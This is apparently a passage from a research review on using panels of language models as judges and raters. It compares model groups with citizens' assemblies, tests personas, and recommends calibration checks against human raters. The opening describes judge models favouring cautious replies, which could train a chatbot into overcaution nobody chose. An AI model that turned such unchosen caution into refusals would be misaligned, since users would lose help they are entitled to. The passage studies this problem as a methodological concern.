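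The problem arises when developers use the verdicts for training. For example, a developer might ask a judge model to compare two replies about whether a chatbot should give medical advice at night, and the judge might prefer the cautious one. The reward model is then trained on a clear win for caution, although the judge might have called the question debatable if asked directly. Over thousands of pairs, such verdicts could teach the chatbot to take a side that nobody chose.

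Better debaters don't solve this. Across every combination of debater and judge, the choice of judge affected the outcome far more than the choice of debater. With GPT-4o as judge, between 33% and 40% of debates ended neutrally, whichever model did the debating. The range was 8% to 11% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 62% to 65% with Llama 3.1 8B. Whether a panel reports a contested question as open or settled therefore depends heavily on which model is the judge.

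### Comparing model groups with citizens' assemblies

The blame experiment used two or three models and had no human panel to compare them with. Flechtner compared groups of five models with real citizens' assemblies on 12 topics, such as climate policy, health care and a local bridge. The models came from the GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 families. Most groups were copies of one model, and some mixed several families. The models answered the survey that assembly members had taken, then discussed the topic for two rounds and answered the survey again.

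| | Citizens' assemblies | Groups of models |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between members' first answers | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that difference after discussion | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| Change in the Deliberative Reason Index | +0.099 | +0.029 |

The models' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, close to the 2.98 for participants in a European deliberative poll. But the models' initial opinions covered only about a third of the human range. Mixing models from different developers raised the average difference in opinion to about 9.5, still half the human figure. Flechtner, who read the transcripts, describes members as elaborating different parts of a shared position and rarely defending incompatible ones.

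Scores on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's preferences fit their reasons, rose when the models' instructions explicitly described the norms of good deliberation. They rose most on the practical question of the bridge and fell on more contested topics, such as whether to restrict begging in Uppsala.

Flechtner concludes that current models can't reliably deliberate on value questions. There is strong evidence that the models' answers varied little at the start, because it comes from answers they gave before any discussion. The comparison between the models' gains and those of assembly members is less fair, because assembly members typically have days and expert briefings, while the models had two rounds and no new information. A longer discussion with the same briefing materials would better test what models can do.

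For a rater panel, the diversity of the raters' initial opinions matters more than how they conduct the discussion. If five models begin with nearly the same opinion, their discussion can't reveal a disagreement between patients and physicians.

### Whether personas supply the missing views

One remedy is to tell each model whose view to represent. Flechtner tried this in a small pilot with 60 discussions on three topics. The researchers sorted real assembly members into five clusters by what those members considered important, then wrote a persona for each cluster. The personas raised the average difference between the panel's members to 27.7, well above the human 18.8, so they may have been closer to caricatures than to typical citizens.

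The Deliberative Reason Index didn't improve. In the human assemblies, members' preferences moved closer together, and their views on the underlying considerations did too, to a lesser extent. The models with personas came to agree more on the considerations but no more on what to do. Flechtner interprets this as models adjusting their reasons to fit their preferences, but the figures would look the same if the models simply conceded each other's points and kept to the policies their personas implied.

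In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models label tutors' strategies in tutoring transcripts, following guidelines written by two experts. Here too, agreement between labels in a preliminary test depended more on the model than on the expert persona in its instructions. The researchers therefore used models from different developers to get a wider range of judgments.

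Some models don't stay in their assigned role. In an experiment in *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents from six model families drafted constitutions, and one agent in each group had to play a hostile "Hegemon". In two of the families, the Hegemon produced agreeable text instead. Its opening proposals were already indistinguishable from cooperative ones, so the debate didn't make it agreeable. A developer who read only the final agreement might conclude that the group had overcome strong opposition.

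Different roles helped in ChatEval, in apparent contrast to these findings, but they served a different purpose there. ChatEval's role descriptions only had to make copies of a model look at different aspects of a reply, whereas a persona that stands in for a patient has to predict how patients weigh those aspects, which is much harder. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *AI Consilium*, a benchmark of medical second opinions written by models, that a specialist label doesn't guarantee specialist competence and can make a model sensitive to irrelevant details of the persona.

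For the tablet answer, a developer can therefore expect more from a specific task, such as "Check whether this drug is dangerous to stop suddenly", than from a persona such as "You are an experienced pharmacist". Experts can write these tasks. In *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, experts prepare the judges' personas, scoring guidelines and audit rules in advance. The framework also separates opinions from facts that can be checked in a log, such as whether an agent used a tool it claimed to have used.

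### Checks before relying on a model panel

Most of these studies used models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones, so their percentages may not apply to a panel built today. Anyone who builds a panel has to test it, and retest it whenever one of its models changes.

Every model should score an answer before it sees another verdict, and the developer should save these scores. If the models speak in turn from the start, only the first one is blind. The developer can also pool the saved scores, without more model calls, and check whether the debate came any closer to human ratings. A fair test gives both methods the same number of model calls. As Bokov and colleagues point out, a group of models usually beats a single answer partly because it gets more attempts.

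A panel should use models from different developers, which reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. No model should judge replies from its own developer's models. If one does, evaluators should report the results with and without its vote.

The panel should judge each pair of replies twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the verdict changes, the developer can record a tie or send the pair to human raters. This doubles the panel's cost, which is still small compared with the cost of human ratings.

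*Developers should compare the panel with people on each criterion and for each role.* Bokov and colleagues had physicians rate reports on 110 medical cases, used those ratings to calibrate an LLM judge criterion by criterion, and then applied it to 190 other cases. A developer could do the same on a smaller scale. For example, people might rate 40 answers about medicines, and the panel's verdict might match theirs as follows.

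| Criterion | Human raters | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer accurate? | Pharmacists | 37 of 40 |
| Is it clear what to do next? | People who take the tablets | 25 of 40 |
| Should a chatbot give this answer? | Representative members of the public | 22 of 40 |

The overall match of 70% could seem good enough for all three criteria or for none. Judging by the separate figures, the developer could use the panel to screen for accuracy and ask people about the other two criteria. Even the accuracy figure is approximate, since with 40 answers the true rate could plausibly lie between 80% and 97%. On the third criterion, the developer should also compare the percentage of the public that would allow an answer with the percentage of the models that would. If 55% of the public and all the models would allow it, the panel agrees with the majority but doesn't show that the public is divided.

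People don't have to rate everything, and the models' disagreements can help decide where their time is best spent. He and colleagues had six models label 6,595 statements from tutoring sessions using an early version of the experts' guidelines. They measured disagreement on each statement by

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose label $c$. With six models, a unanimous vote gives 0, a five-to-one vote 0.25, an even split between two labels 0.39, and six different labels 1. Experts then labelled some of the most disputed statements and explained their reasons, and a model used these explanations to revise the guidelines. With the revised guidelines, models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for guidelines that the experts had refined over six months of weekly meetings.

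Searching for disputed cases misses errors that all the models make. Afrasyab's stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that four judges had unanimously passed, and such a search would have skipped all of them. Human raters should therefore also see a random sample of the answers on which the models agree.
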